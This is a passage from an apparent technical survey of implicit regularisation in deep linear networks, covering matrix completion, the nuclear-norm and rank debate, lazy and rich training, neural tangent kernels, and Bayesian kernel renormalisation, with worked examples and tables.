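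The argument about unseen directions needs only updates that are sums of training inputs, so it also covers finite steps, steps computed from a few examples, and momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. Methods that rescale each coordinate separately can leave the span of the training inputs. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) notes that coordinate descent and preconditioned gradient descent may reach a different solution even in ordinary least squares.

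The solution also depends on the architecture. In a diagonal linear network every weight matrix is diagonal, so each input coordinate has its own chain of weights, and θᵢ is the product of the weights in chain i. This network can represent the same positive vectors as before, but gradient descent selects a different one because the gradient for each weight contains the other weights in its chain, which makes large coordinates grow faster than small ones. Suppose each chain has two equal positive weights. On the same training example, θ₁ then grows by a factor e^r while θ₂ grows by e^(2r), where r is the training error accumulated over time. If both coordinates start at 10⁻⁶, θ ends at about (0.0016, 2.499). This is close to (0, 2.5), the fitting vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimising that sum favours sparse vectors, which have few non-zero entries.

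### Filling in a matrix

If every training input has a complete label vector, depth does not affect the solution, even when the network has several outputs. An exact fit determines the end-to-end map on the directions spanned by the training inputs, and small initial weights keep the map near zero on the others. Depth can affect the solution when each example has labels for only some of the outputs.

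Matrix completion is the standard case. The task is to recover the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones, for example to predict how users would rate films they have not seen. For a linear network, each input vector picks out one column of the matrix, and each training example gives a single output coordinate. The known entries form the training set, and the average error on the others is the test error. Recovery is possible if the matrix has low rank, that is, few non-zero singular values. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 free parameters.

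Without a hidden layer, every entry of the matrix is a separate weight. A missing entry never receives a gradient, so if its prediction starts at zero, it stays zero. Adding one hidden layer gives matrix factorisation, in which each entry is the dot product of a row of W(2) and a column of W(1). Fitting one known entry therefore also changes the predictions for other entries in its row and column.

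Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent on the two factors often recovered low-rank matrices, even when the hidden layer was wide enough to represent a matrix of any rank. They conjectured that if the solution converges to an exact fit as the initial weights shrink to zero, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of all exact fits. The conjecture was attractive because explicitly minimising the nuclear norm is proven to recover a low-rank matrix from enough of its entries, under certain conditions.

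They proved the conjecture for a special case of matrix sensing, a more general problem in which each observation is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The weights of each observation form a measurement matrix, and the proof requires these measurement matrices to commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The training path then has a simple exponential form. With the observation M₁₁ + 2M₂₂ = 5, as in the diagonal example above, M₂₂ grows much faster than M₁₁ and ends near 2.5, which gives a matrix of rank one with the smallest possible nuclear norm. When the measurement matrices do not commute, as is usual in matrix completion, the order of small updates matters and the exponential formula fails.

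The evidence for these cases came from experiments. Gunasekar and colleagues generated 150,000 completion problems on symmetric 3 × 3 matrices and discarded those without an admissible solution. For most of the remaining problems, gradient descent from small initial weights found a solution with nearly minimal nuclear norm. They also used the MovieLens collection of about 100,000 ratings from 943 users on 1,682 films. Gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391 and a value of 20,912 for gradient descent on the matrix itself. Although its nuclear norm was not minimal, the solution found by gradient descent on the factors had the lowest test error of the three, at 0.263, compared with 0.288 for the solution of minimal nuclear norm and 1.000 for gradient descent on the matrix itself.

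### How fast each singular value grows

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, replaced the search for a norm with an equation for the training path. Let σ be a singular value of the end-to-end map, with singular vectors u and v, and let q be the rate at which the loss would fall if σ alone increased. Under gradient flow with balanced weights,

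τ dσ/dt = (L + 1) σ^(2 − 2/(L+1)) q.

When the inputs are whitened and the weights are aligned, q is s − σ, and the equation reduces to the single-mode equation in Saxe and colleagues' solution. The general equation holds without either condition, including when the singular vectors rotate during training, and it also applies to matrix completion.

Balanced layers share their singular values, so each matrix contributes σ^(1/(L+1)) to the product. The gradient for one layer contains the product of the other L layers, and the resulting update is multiplied by those L layers again when it changes the end-to-end map. These two multiplications give the factor σ^(2L/(L+1)) in the equation, and all L + 1 layers contribute equally to the change in σ. The rotation of u and v does not contribute, because a unit vector can only move at right angles to itself.

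The next table shows the speed of a large and a small singular value when q = 1 and τ = 1. The last column gives the size of the weaker of two singular values when the stronger reaches 1. Both start at 0.001, and q for the weaker one is always half that for the stronger.

| Hidden layers | Speed at σ = 1 | Speed at σ = 0.01 | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
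| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0065 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.0038 |

Each extra layer speeds up the growth of large singular values and slows the growth of small ones. If a few large singular values are enough to fit the known entries, the error vanishes before the others have grown, and the final matrix has approximately low rank.

Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When many entries were known, networks of every depth and nuclear norm minimisation all recovered the matrix. When few were known, networks with two or three hidden layers had much lower test errors than networks with one. Their solutions had a higher nuclear norm than needed to fit the known entries, but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest. Minimal rank and minimal nuclear norm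 coincide when enough entries are known, so researchers could easily have mistaken one for the other in the earlier experiments.

Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of hidden layers. The limiting solution still has minimal nuclear norm, so the proof does not explain the benefit of depth. Cohen and Razin report that, under mild conditions, no loss function for the end-to-end map has a gradient flow that follows the same path as the layered network, so adding an explicit penalty to the loss cannot reproduce the effect of depth on that path. Their result concerns the whole path, and the endpoint might still minimise some other quantity.

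### Norm or rank

The norm and rank explanations make opposite predictions for a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem in Razin and Cohen (2020), *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. The matrix has rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), where w is the missing entry. At w = 0, both singular values are 1, and the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2. At w = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is much larger but the matrix is much closer to rank one. Every norm eventually grows as w moves away from zero, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

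In the singular-value equation, the exponent of σ is at least 1 when the network has at least one hidden layer, so a shrinking singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size and never reaches zero in finite time. The determinant of the end-to-end map therefore cannot change sign. Every exact fit has determinant −1, but about half of all random starts have a positive determinant. From such a start, the network can approach the training data only if w grows. |w| must exceed 8.1 when all three known entries are within 0.1 of their targets, and 98 when they are within 0.01. Every norm of the end-to-end map then diverges as the loss approaches zero, at any depth with a hidden layer. Razin and Cohen also show that the effect persists when the known entries contain small errors and the weights are slightly unbalanced.

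The theorem shows that norms cannot explain gradient descent's preference in every case, but it does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that the limiting solution exists. It also gives no reason to expect good predictions, because the test error grows without limit whatever finite value the missing entry really has.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted the conjecture using an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm starts with a rank-one matrix and trains it until it stops improving. If another matrix would fit better, the algorithm adds a tiny new component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then trains again with the rank limit raised by one. It repeats this until no further component helps.

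Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow with one hidden layer behaves the same way when the initial weights are infinitesimal. Near zero, the components of the map grow exponentially at different rates, and the fastest soon becomes much larger than the others. Training then approaches a point where the best rank-one map has stopped improving. The remaining components are still tiny, and the fastest-growing of them starts the next stage. The argument requires a unique fastest direction at each stage and some further technical assumptions.

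The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), where x is unknown, shows how greedy learning differs from minimising the nuclear norm. Minimising the nuclear norm gives x = 1, where the norm is 4 and the matrix has rank two. Setting x = 4 gives a matrix of rank one with a larger nuclear norm, 5. Greedy learning finds this rank-one matrix in its first stage and stops. Its preference for low rank improves generalisation if the true matrix has rank one, but may not otherwise.

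"Greedy low-rank learning" describes gradient descent's preference more accurately than "rank minimisation", because a greedy search can miss the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The term "greedy low-rank learning" also leaves open whether the preference is specific to gradient descent or would also appear in random weights that fit the known entries.

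For networks with more hidden layers, Li and colleagues proved a corresponding result only for the early part of training, starting from small multiples of the identity matrix. They also found that deeper networks depend less on very small initial weights. To keep the weaker singular value below 0.01 in the example behind the table, a network with one hidden layer must start with end-to-end singular values of at most 0.0001, whereas one with two can start at about 0.0018. Each layer's singular values can then start at 0.12 instead of 0.01, which is much closer to ordinary practice.

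### Random examples and large steps

Most of these results describe gradient flow on the full training set, while practical training takes finite steps and often uses a few examples at a time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that the modes still appear in stages under these conditions. It derives a separate stochastic equation for each mode, assuming aligned and balanced weights. The noise along a mode is strongest before the network has fully learned that mode. If the labels are noiseless, the noise along the mode then dies away, and the mode settles at the same strength as under gradient flow. With noisy labels, the strength keeps fluctuating around its final value. Experiments without aligned or balanced weights gave qualitatively similar results.

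The analysis uses whitened inputs and draws new examples at every step, so only one end-to-end map is optimal. It therefore does not test which map training reaches when several fit the data. Earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests that noise can strengthen the bias towards simple maps. Pesme and colleagues (2021) found that noise leads diagonal linear networks to sparser solutions.

In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove that, for diagonal networks of any depth, gradient descent with suitably small finite steps converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different starting point. The shift in the starting point is at most proportional to the largest step size. They also extend the analysis to stochastic gradients. In the two-coordinate example, a shift that doubled the starting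 value of θ₁ would raise its final value only from about 0.0016 to 0.0032. Earlier error bounds for deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps, so this result makes gradient flow a much better guide to practical training.

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, exceeds 2/η, so larger steps can change which solution it reaches. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks that add the outputs of several parallel chains of matrices. Under gradient flow, the chain with the largest initial weights learns a mode and the others stay near zero. With two chains of 20 matrices each and a mode of strength 1, the sharpness is 20 if one chain carries the whole mode and about 10.7 if each carries half. Step sizes between 0.1 and about 0.19 therefore make the first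 arrangement unstable but not the second. Training first concentrates the mode in one chain, then begins to oscillate, and the oscillations gradually spread the mode across both.

In their setting the loss specifies the whole end-to-end map, so both arrangements give the same predictions. The step size therefore changes how the network represents the map but not how well it generalises. For ordinary networks with a single chain and balanced initial weights, Kim and Lee report that large steps do not qualitatively change the balance between layers.

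### The restriction to small initial weights

The preference for low rank depends on where training starts. Wendin and Altafini limit the conclusion to cases where "the initialization is near the origin", and they treat balanced and aligned weights as special cases. When training starts further from the origin, the network learns all singular values at the same time. The survey assumes enough data to determine a unique end-to-end map, so this observation concerns the order of learning. Even so, greedy low-rank learning needs some singular values to stay tiny while others grow, which doesn't happen when the network learns them all together.

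Cohen and Razin reply that small weights are almost balanced, and that the imbalance shrinks relative to the weights during training. Suppose the two weights of a mode start at 0.02 and 0.01. The difference between their squares is 0.0003 and never changes. By the time their product reaches 1, this difference is only 0.03 per cent of either square. The balanced equations then describe training well even though the weights did not start balanced. Balanced weights can also represent every linear map, so balance does not limit the possible solutions.

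This reply does not hold for larger weights. If the two weights start at 2 and 0.1, the factor a² + b² from the single-mode solution rises only from 4.0 to about 4.5 as their product grows to 1. Strong and weak modes then approach their final strengths at almost the same relative rate. Large initial weights can bring the network close to a model with a fixed kernel.

How small the initial weights must be in practice depends on depth. In the matrix-completion experiments, Arora and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 0.001. Reducing it further made no visible difference in networks with two or three hidden layers, but it strengthened the preference for low rank in networks with one. They suspected that a network with one hidden layer would need initial weights far smaller than people normally use to match the deeper networks.

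## Networks treated as fixed kernels, and when that fails

Kernel methods predict the label of a new input by combining the training labels, with weights that depend on a kernel K(x, x′), which measures the similarity between two inputs. Every neural network trained by gradient flow also has a kernel, which usually changes during training. If this kernel stays fixed, the training equations become linear, and theorists can solve them for any dataset without assuming whitened inputs or aligned weights.

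### The kernel of a linear network

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, f(x) = v·Wx, where W is the first weight matrix and v holds the N output weights. The derivative of f(x) with respect to vᵢ is (Wx)ᵢ, and its derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is vᵢxⱼ. Gradient flow changes each weight in proportion to its derivative at each training input, multiplied by the error there. The prediction for any input x therefore follows

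τ df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x_μ)(y_μ − f(x_μ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples x_μ. To obtain K, multiply the derivatives at the two inputs weight by weight and add the products:

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + |v|² x·x′.

The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the first layer. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) defined this kernel for neural networks in general and named it.

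With one input coordinate and one hidden unit, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. The factor a² + b² is also the speed at which a mode is learned, as shown earlier. If both weights start at 0.1 and the target strength is 1, this factor grows a hundredfold during training, from 0.02 to 2. If the weights start at 10 and 0, it grows only from 100 to about 100.02. Training is called lazy when the kernel stays almost fixed, as in the second case, and rich when it changes with the data.

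A network can also be lazy because it is very wide. Jacot and colleagues divide each weight by the square root of its layer's input width inside the network and train the undivided number. This slows the first layer by a factor N0 and the output layer by a factor N, so the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = (1/N)(Wx)·(Wx′) + (1/N0)|v|² x·x′.

When the weights are drawn from the prior, the first term is an average over N independent hidden units, and |v|² is a sum of N small independent terms. As N grows, both converge to their expected values, so the kernel approaches 2σ² x·x′/N0, a fixed multiple of the inner product.

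The kernel also stays there during training. The weight equations give, for example,

τ d|v|²/dt = (2/N) Σ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) f(x_μ),

and the first term of the kernel likewise changes at a rate proportional to 1/N. The predictions change at a rate that does not shrink with N. With a fixed number of examples, a wide enough network therefore fits the data before its kernel has moved noticeably. Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any depth and for smooth nonlinear networks. For a linear network with L hidden layers, their formula reduces to (L + 1)σ^(2L) x·x′/N0.

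According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the predictions of such wide networks converge uniformly to those of training with the fixed kernel, so the kernel's test error is a good approximation of the network's. An infinitely wide linear network with fifty hidden layers trains exactly like linear regression, apart from a change in speed. The initial plateau disappears, and Advani and Saxe's formulas for linear regression apply at every depth.

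### The matching Gaussian process

*Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for the Bayesian treatment in detail. The input kernel is K0(x, x′) = σ² x·x′/N0. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights v, the random first layer makes the outputs jointly Gaussian with covariance |v|²K0 at any width. Under the prior, |v|² has mean σ² and a relative spread of √(2/N) for N hidden units, which is about 14 per cent for 100 units and 1.4 per cent for 10,000. At infinite width the spread vanishes, so the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian under the prior, and the network is a Gaussian process with kernel σ²K0. Each further hidden layer multiplies the kernel by another σ², so L hidden layers give σ^(2L)K0.

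Conditioning a Gaussian process on data is a standard calculation. At temperature T the posterior mean is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + T I)⁻¹y,

where K is now the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and those inputs, and y holds the labels. As T goes to zero, the factor σ^(2L) cancels, and the mean is the minimum-norm interpolant at every depth.

The factor does affect the variance. In the running example, with training input (1, 2) and label 5, the prediction for the unseen input (2, −1) has mean 0 and variance 2.5σ^(2L+2). If σ² = 2, the variance rises from 5 with no hidden layers to 160 with five, but if σ² = 1, depth has no effect.

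In this limit, a trained network has the same distribution of predictions as a sample from the Bayesian posterior, provided that training starts from a prior draw and reaches zero error. The two distributions could differ only if the average squared length of the product of the upper layers differed, and it is σ^(2L) in both cases.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The drawback of this simplicity is that the labels do not affect how the hidden layers represent the inputs. Helias and colleagues explain this by comparing how the prior and the data contribute to the log-probability of |v|². The prior's contribution grows with N, and the data's grows with P. If P stays fixed while N goes to infinity, the prior determines |v|² whatever the labels are. Li and Sompolinsky's calculation lets P grow in proportion to N, so the data can also affect |v|².

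Gradient flow changes the hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the two terms of the limiting kernel are equal, so half of the change in the output comes from the first layer. But the change is spread over so many units that each moves very little, and the similarities between inputs stay as they were at the start.

With a fixed kernel, as in linear regression, predictions along unseen directions keep their initial values throughout training. In matrix completion the same happens to every missing entry, because at infinite width the kernel no longer links different outputs. The hidden layer then loses the bias towards low rank that made it useful. Since lazy training minimises the Euclidean norm of the matrix entries, it cannot recover a low-rank matrix until a fixed fraction of all entries is known, however large the matrix. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth,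 Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with minimising the nuclear norm, which needs far fewer entries when the rank is small.

### From lazy to rich in diagonal networks

Woodworth and colleagues also found a formula for what happens between the lazy and rich extremes. They studied a diagonal network in which each coordinate has two chains, so that θᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². All weights start at the same value w₀. The two chains then cancel, and θ starts at zero without the network sitting on a saddle. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the fit that minimises

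Q(θ) = w₀² Σ q(θᵢ/w₀²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When the initial weights are large, z is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so training finds the minimum-norm interpolant, as a fixed kernel would. When w₀ is tiny, z is large and q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, which is nearly proportional to |z| over the relevant range, so training finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. No fixed kernel does this, because fixed kernels always minimise a quadratic norm.

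Applied to the running example, the formula gives the following solutions.

| Initial weight w₀ | Final θ |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) |

All four fit the training example exactly. Which one predicts best depends on the true map. If only r of the N0 entries of the true θ are non-zero, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log N0 for the rich solution and to N0 for the lazy one. If the true θ is (1, 2), small initial weights make the predictions worse.

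With one hidden layer, moderately large initial weights are enough to get close to the lazy solution, but getting close to the sparse one can require exponentially small weights, which lengthen the initial plateau. With two or more hidden layers, the weights needed to approach the sparse solution are no longer exponentially small. This may explain why Arora and colleagues saw a benefit from depth in matrix completion at practical initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest initial weights that still generalise well. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initial weights lay close to the boundary of lazy training.

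A wide network can train lazily even if its initial outputs are close to zero. In a matrix factorisation of width N whose weights start as random numbers of variance w², the entries of the product have a typical size of w²√N, while the squared length of each row of the first factor is about w²N, which is √N times larger. Woodworth and colleagues found that this larger quantity determines whether training is lazy. They proved this for commuting measurements, and their matrix-completion experiments supported it.

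The relative size of the layers' weights matters too. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves training exactly for networks with one hidden layer, across the range from lazy to rich, assuming whitened inputs and a fixed form of imbalance between the layers.

### Silent alignment

A kernel that changes during training can still describe the trained network, provided it changes early enough. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, showed how this happens in linear networks with small initial weights and whitened inputs. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, "whitened" means that all non-zero singular values of X are equal.

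At the start, the predictions are close to zero, so the errors are nearly equal to the labels. Let β be the unit vector along the minimum-norm interpolant. The gradient makes every row of W grow along β, and the balance between the layers then forces W to be approximately vβᵀ. Substituting this into the kernel of a network with one hidden layer gives

K(x, x′) = |v|² (x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)).

The second term makes two inputs more similar if they agree along the direction that matters for the task. After this point, only the factor |v|² grows, and it cancels from the kernel prediction at T = 0. The trained network therefore makes the same predictions as a kernel method that uses the network's final kernel.

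Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the kernel turns towards β before the loss has visibly fallen. For a task of strength s, alignment takes time of order 1/s, but the loss falls only after about (1/s) ln(s/σ²). With s = 1 and σ² = 10⁻⁴, the loss takes about nine times as long to fall as the kernel takes to align. With L hidden layers, the second term gains a factor L, so the final kernel is L + 1 times as large along β as in perpendicular directions. In deeper networks, shrinking the initial weights lengthens both times in the same way, so the theory does not guarantee a clear gap between them, although alignment still came first in simulations.

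A learned kernel does not necessarily improve predictions. With one output, β is a seen direction, so the added term does not link unseen directions to the training inputs. At T = 0, the fixed and learned kernels both give the minimum-norm interpolant. The learned kernel can still help if the network is later trained on a related task.

With unwhitened inputs, the rows of W first turn towards Σxxβ instead of β. If the eigenvalues of Σxx are 4 and 1 and β lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, this first direction is 31 degrees away from β. The rows then have to turn towards β while the loss falls, so the alignment is no longer silent. The final kernel of a linear network still reproduces the learned map, because that map is the minimum-norm interpolant whether or not the alignment is silent.

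Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee. Atanasov and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel stopped changing direction at about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. The final kernel predicted the network's outputs well, but the initial kernel did not. On a set of less thoroughly whitened photographs, the final kernel was less accurate but still much better than the initial one.

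### What one gradient step adds

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how the hidden layers change in a single step of gradient descent, and when that change improves predictions. They studied infinitely wide networks outside the lazy regime, dividing the output by the width N instead of √N and scaling up the learning rate to match. The initial output then vanishes as N grows, and the weights have to move much further to fit the labels. Whether the hidden layers stay fixed at infinite width therefore depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with N.

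They track the feature kernel of each hidden layer, the average over its units of the product of their values at two inputs. With initial weights of variance 1 before scaling, this kernel starts as x·x′/N0 in every layer. Let K be the matrix of its values on the training inputs. After one step of size η, the feature kernel of layer ℓ is

K + (η²d_ℓ/P²) K y yᵀ K, where d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added matrix has rank one and points in the direction Ky, which combines the labels with the similarities between inputs. The coefficients d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1, 5 and 14. They increase with depth because each layer also receives the changes made in the layers below it.

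Bhandarkar and Hanin used ridge regression (L2 regularisation) to make predictions from this kernel. The formula is the same as for the posterior mean above, with T as the penalty. The new kernel multiplies every ridge prediction by the same number c, which is at least 1.

In the running example, K is the single number 2.5. With a penalty of 2.5, ridge regression predicts 2.5, half the training label of 5. One step of size 0.2 raises the kernel value in the first layer to 8.75 and the prediction to 3.89, so c is about 1.56. In the third layer, the kernel value reaches 90 and the prediction reaches 4.86. The prediction for the unseen input (2, −1) stays at 0 throughout. Without a penalty, c equals 1 and the step doesn't change any prediction, just as silent alignment left the minimum-norm interpolant unchanged.

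Ridge regression shrinks predictions most along directions in which the inputs vary little. Multiplying the predictions by c restores them along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, but leaves them partly shrunk along the others. For small penalties, the multiplication lowers the bias and raises the variance compared with ordinary ridge regression.

Whether the exchange pays off depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin let P and N0 grow together, with α0 below 1. Their inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. The true θ has length 1, ρ is the cosine of its angle with the special direction, and the label noise has variance ν². They proved that one step can beat the best ridge regression on the original inputs if

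(1 + γα0)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − α0)²) < ρ²/ν² < (1 + γα0)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − α0)³).

With α0 = 0.2 and γ = 10, the condition holds when ρ²/ν² is between about 0.13 and 0.48. A true map at 60 degrees to the special direction, with noise of variance 1, gives a ratio of 0.25, which meets the condition. With γ = 1, the lower bound is 1.125, which no map can reach at that noise level because ρ² is at most 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and one step may also help when the ratio is above the upper bound.

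If the inputs are isotropic (γ = 0), or if the special direction is irrelevant to the task (ρ = 0), the step never helps, and ridge regression with T = ν² has the lowest test error of all combinations of penalty and step size. This is expected for isotropic inputs, because the best ridge penalty already gives the posterior mean when weights and noise are Gaussian.

The step must also have a strong enough effect, which depends on η²d_ℓ/N0. This quantity has to stay roughly constant as the dimension grows. With 1,000 input dimensions, a value of 1 requires a step size of about 32 in the first layer, but only about 1 in the fourteenth, so depth can replace a large learning rate. Simulations with up to 5,000 input dimensions closely matched the predicted test errors.

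The result is only modest evidence that learned features help. The entire gain comes from multiplying the ridge prediction by one number. The gradient step chooses that number from the data, but a statistician could tune it without a network. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite Freeman (2025), who showed that scaling up the minimum-norm interpolant can reduce test error when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The result also covers only the first step of training, and the predictions come from ridge regression on one hidden layer, not from the network's own output. The failure on isotropic inputs may be specific to linear networks, since Ba and colleagues (2022) found that one step can improve a nonlinear network with one hidden layer even on such inputs.

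## Computing the posterior layer by layer

Li and Sompolinsky let P and N grow together, with α = P/N fixed, so that the labels still affect |v|², the squared length of the product of the upper layers. They integrate the weights out of the posterior one matrix at a time, starting at the output. Integrating out a matrix means averaging over all its possible values, weighted by their prior probability. The calculation is simplest for one output and an exact fit (zero temperature).

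### From the output back to the inputs

Hold the hidden layers fixed at first, and let X_L be the N × P matrix of activations in the last hidden layer. The outputs on the training inputs are sums of Gaussian readout weights, so they are jointly Gaussian, with covariance K_L = σ²X_LᵀX_L/N. The probability density that these outputs equal the labels y is proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀK_L⁻¹y) / √(det K_L).

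The readout weights no longer appear, and the hidden weights enter only through K_L.

The next step is to integrate out the weight matrix that feeds the last hidden layer. Under the prior, the layer's N units are independent, and the P activations of each unit are jointly Gaussian with covariance K_{L−1}, the kernel of the layer below. Averaging over all N units reduces the problem to an integral over a single number u. As N and P grow, the integrand becomes so sharply peaked that a single value of u determines the result. The density then has the same form as before, with uK_{L−1} in place of K_L.

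Each further hidden layer adds another factor, and Li and Sompolinsky show that all the factors are equal at the peak. The result is the input kernel K0 multiplied by u^L, a rescaling called kernel renormalisation. When N is smaller than P, the hidden kernels have no inverse, and the hidden weights have to adapt because the readout alone can no longer fit the labels. This changes the intermediate steps but not the final equation for u.

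With one hidden layer there is a shorter route to u. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks*, integrate out the first layer and keep the ones above it. For a given v, the training outputs are again jointly Gaussian with covariance qK0, where q = |v|². For large N, the logarithm of the posterior density of q is, up to a constant,

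(N/2)(ln q − q/σ²) − (P/2)(ln q + r/q), where r = yᵀK0⁻¹y/P.

The first part comes from the prior and has its maximum at q = σ². The second comes from the labels and has its maximum at q = r. The peak of the sum lies between the two, and setting the slope to zero gives 1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/u). For L hidden layers, Li and Sompolinsky obtain

1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/u^L),

where u^L is the posterior average of |v|².

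The number r measures how large a readout it takes to fit the labels directly from the inputs. It equals N0|θ̂|²/(σ²P), where θ̂ is the minimum-norm interpolant. Without hidden layers, the prior gives each entry of θ a variance of σ²/N0, so the part of θ in the P seen directions has an expected squared length of σ²P/N0. Thus r is the squared length of θ̂ divided by this expected squared length. At r = 4, fitting the labels takes a readout twice as long as is typical under this prior.

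With σ² = 1, one hidden layer and α = 0.5 (twice as many hidden units as examples), the equation becomes u² − 0.5u − 0.5r = 0. If r = 4, u is about 1.69, and if r = 0.25, u is about 0.68. At infinite width, u would be 1 in both cases.

### The same mean, a different variance

For a given v, the factor q cancels from the mean prediction at zero temperature, just as σ^(2L) did at infinite width, so averaging over q leaves the mean prediction unchanged. The posterior mean is therefore the minimum-norm interpolant at every width and depth, for any labels. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's version of the argument holds for finite networks and requires only that K0 is invertible.

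The factor doesn't cancel in the variance, which is

(σ²/N0) × |x⊥|² × u^L,

with x⊥ again the unseen part of x. The number of hidden units, the number of layers and the labels affect the variance through u^L alone. The squared bias depends on none of the network's settings.

The running example shows the effect in a very small network. With the training input (1, 2), the label 5 and σ² = 1, r is 10. Without hidden layers, the prediction for the unseen input (2, −1) has mean 0 and variance 2.5. Adding a hidden layer of two units, so that α is again 0.5, leaves the mean at 0 but raises the variance to 6.8, because the exact posterior average of |v|² is about 2.74. The equation for large networks gives u = 2.5 and a variance of 6.25, which is surprisingly close for a network with six weights.

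Above zero temperature, the mean becomes the ridge prediction from the input kernel with penalty T/u^L, so the predictions shrink less when u^L is larger.

### When width helps

At infinite width u^L equals σ^(2L), and as the network gets narrower u^L moves steadily towards r. Whether extra width lowers the test error depends on which is larger, σ^(2L) or r. If σ^(2L) exceeds r, typical maps under the prior are larger than the labels require. A narrower network corrects more of this excess, and its posterior samples vary less on new inputs. With σ² = 1, L = 1 and r = 0.25, u falls from 1 at infinite width to 0.68 at N = 2P and 0.37 at N = P/2. If r exceeds σ^(2L), wider networks have lower test error.

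In the limit of very narrow networks, the variance approaches |θ̂|²|x⊥|²/P, so how much the predictions vary no longer depends on the prior variance, only on the training data. Narrow networks are also less sensitive to a badly chosen prior. As σ² increases, the product σ²u^L grows without limit when N > P, but when N = P/2 it never exceeds 2σ²r, whose value does not depend on σ².

Li and Sompolinsky tested the equations on inputs that form clusters, as images of the same digit do. Each training input was the centre of a cluster, and each test input was one of these centres, slightly shrunk, plus Gaussian noise. The experiment on width used 300 training examples in 1,000 dimensions, and the noise supplied 5 per cent of a test input's squared length. Only about 3.5 per cent of that squared length then lies outside the span of the training inputs, compared with 70 per cent for a fresh random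 input, so good predictions are possible with few examples. The labels came from a linear teacher with a little noise. Li and Sompolinsky used Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise and samples from the posterior if it runs long enough.

For inputs whose entries are independent with variance 1, σ²r is on average the squared length of the teacher's θ plus ν²/(1 − α0), where ν² is the variance of the label noise. In this experiment it is about 1.01. With one hidden layer, widening the network increases the test error when σ⁴ > σ²r. When Li and Sompolinsky used σ = 0.5, where σ⁴ is 0.06, the test error fell as they added hidden units. With σ = 1.3, where σ⁴ is 2.86, it rose. Both networks could fit every training label, so one could not have predicted whether the error would rise or fall by counting weights.

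### When depth saturates

At infinite width, the variance of a very deep network vanishes or explodes unless σ² is exactly 1. At fixed α, the outcome is much less sensitive to the exact value of σ². The table gives u^L for σ² = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Hidden layers | r = 4 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 0.28 |
| Limit | 4 | 0.25 |

At infinite width, every entry would be 1. At α = 0.5, adding layers has much the same effect as narrowing the network, since both move the variance from the value set by the prior towards the one set by the labels.

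The limit follows from the equation for u. If u^L is to settle at some finite value V as L grows, u itself must approach 1. Putting u = 1 on the left-hand side gives

V = ασ²r / (1 − σ²(1 − α)).

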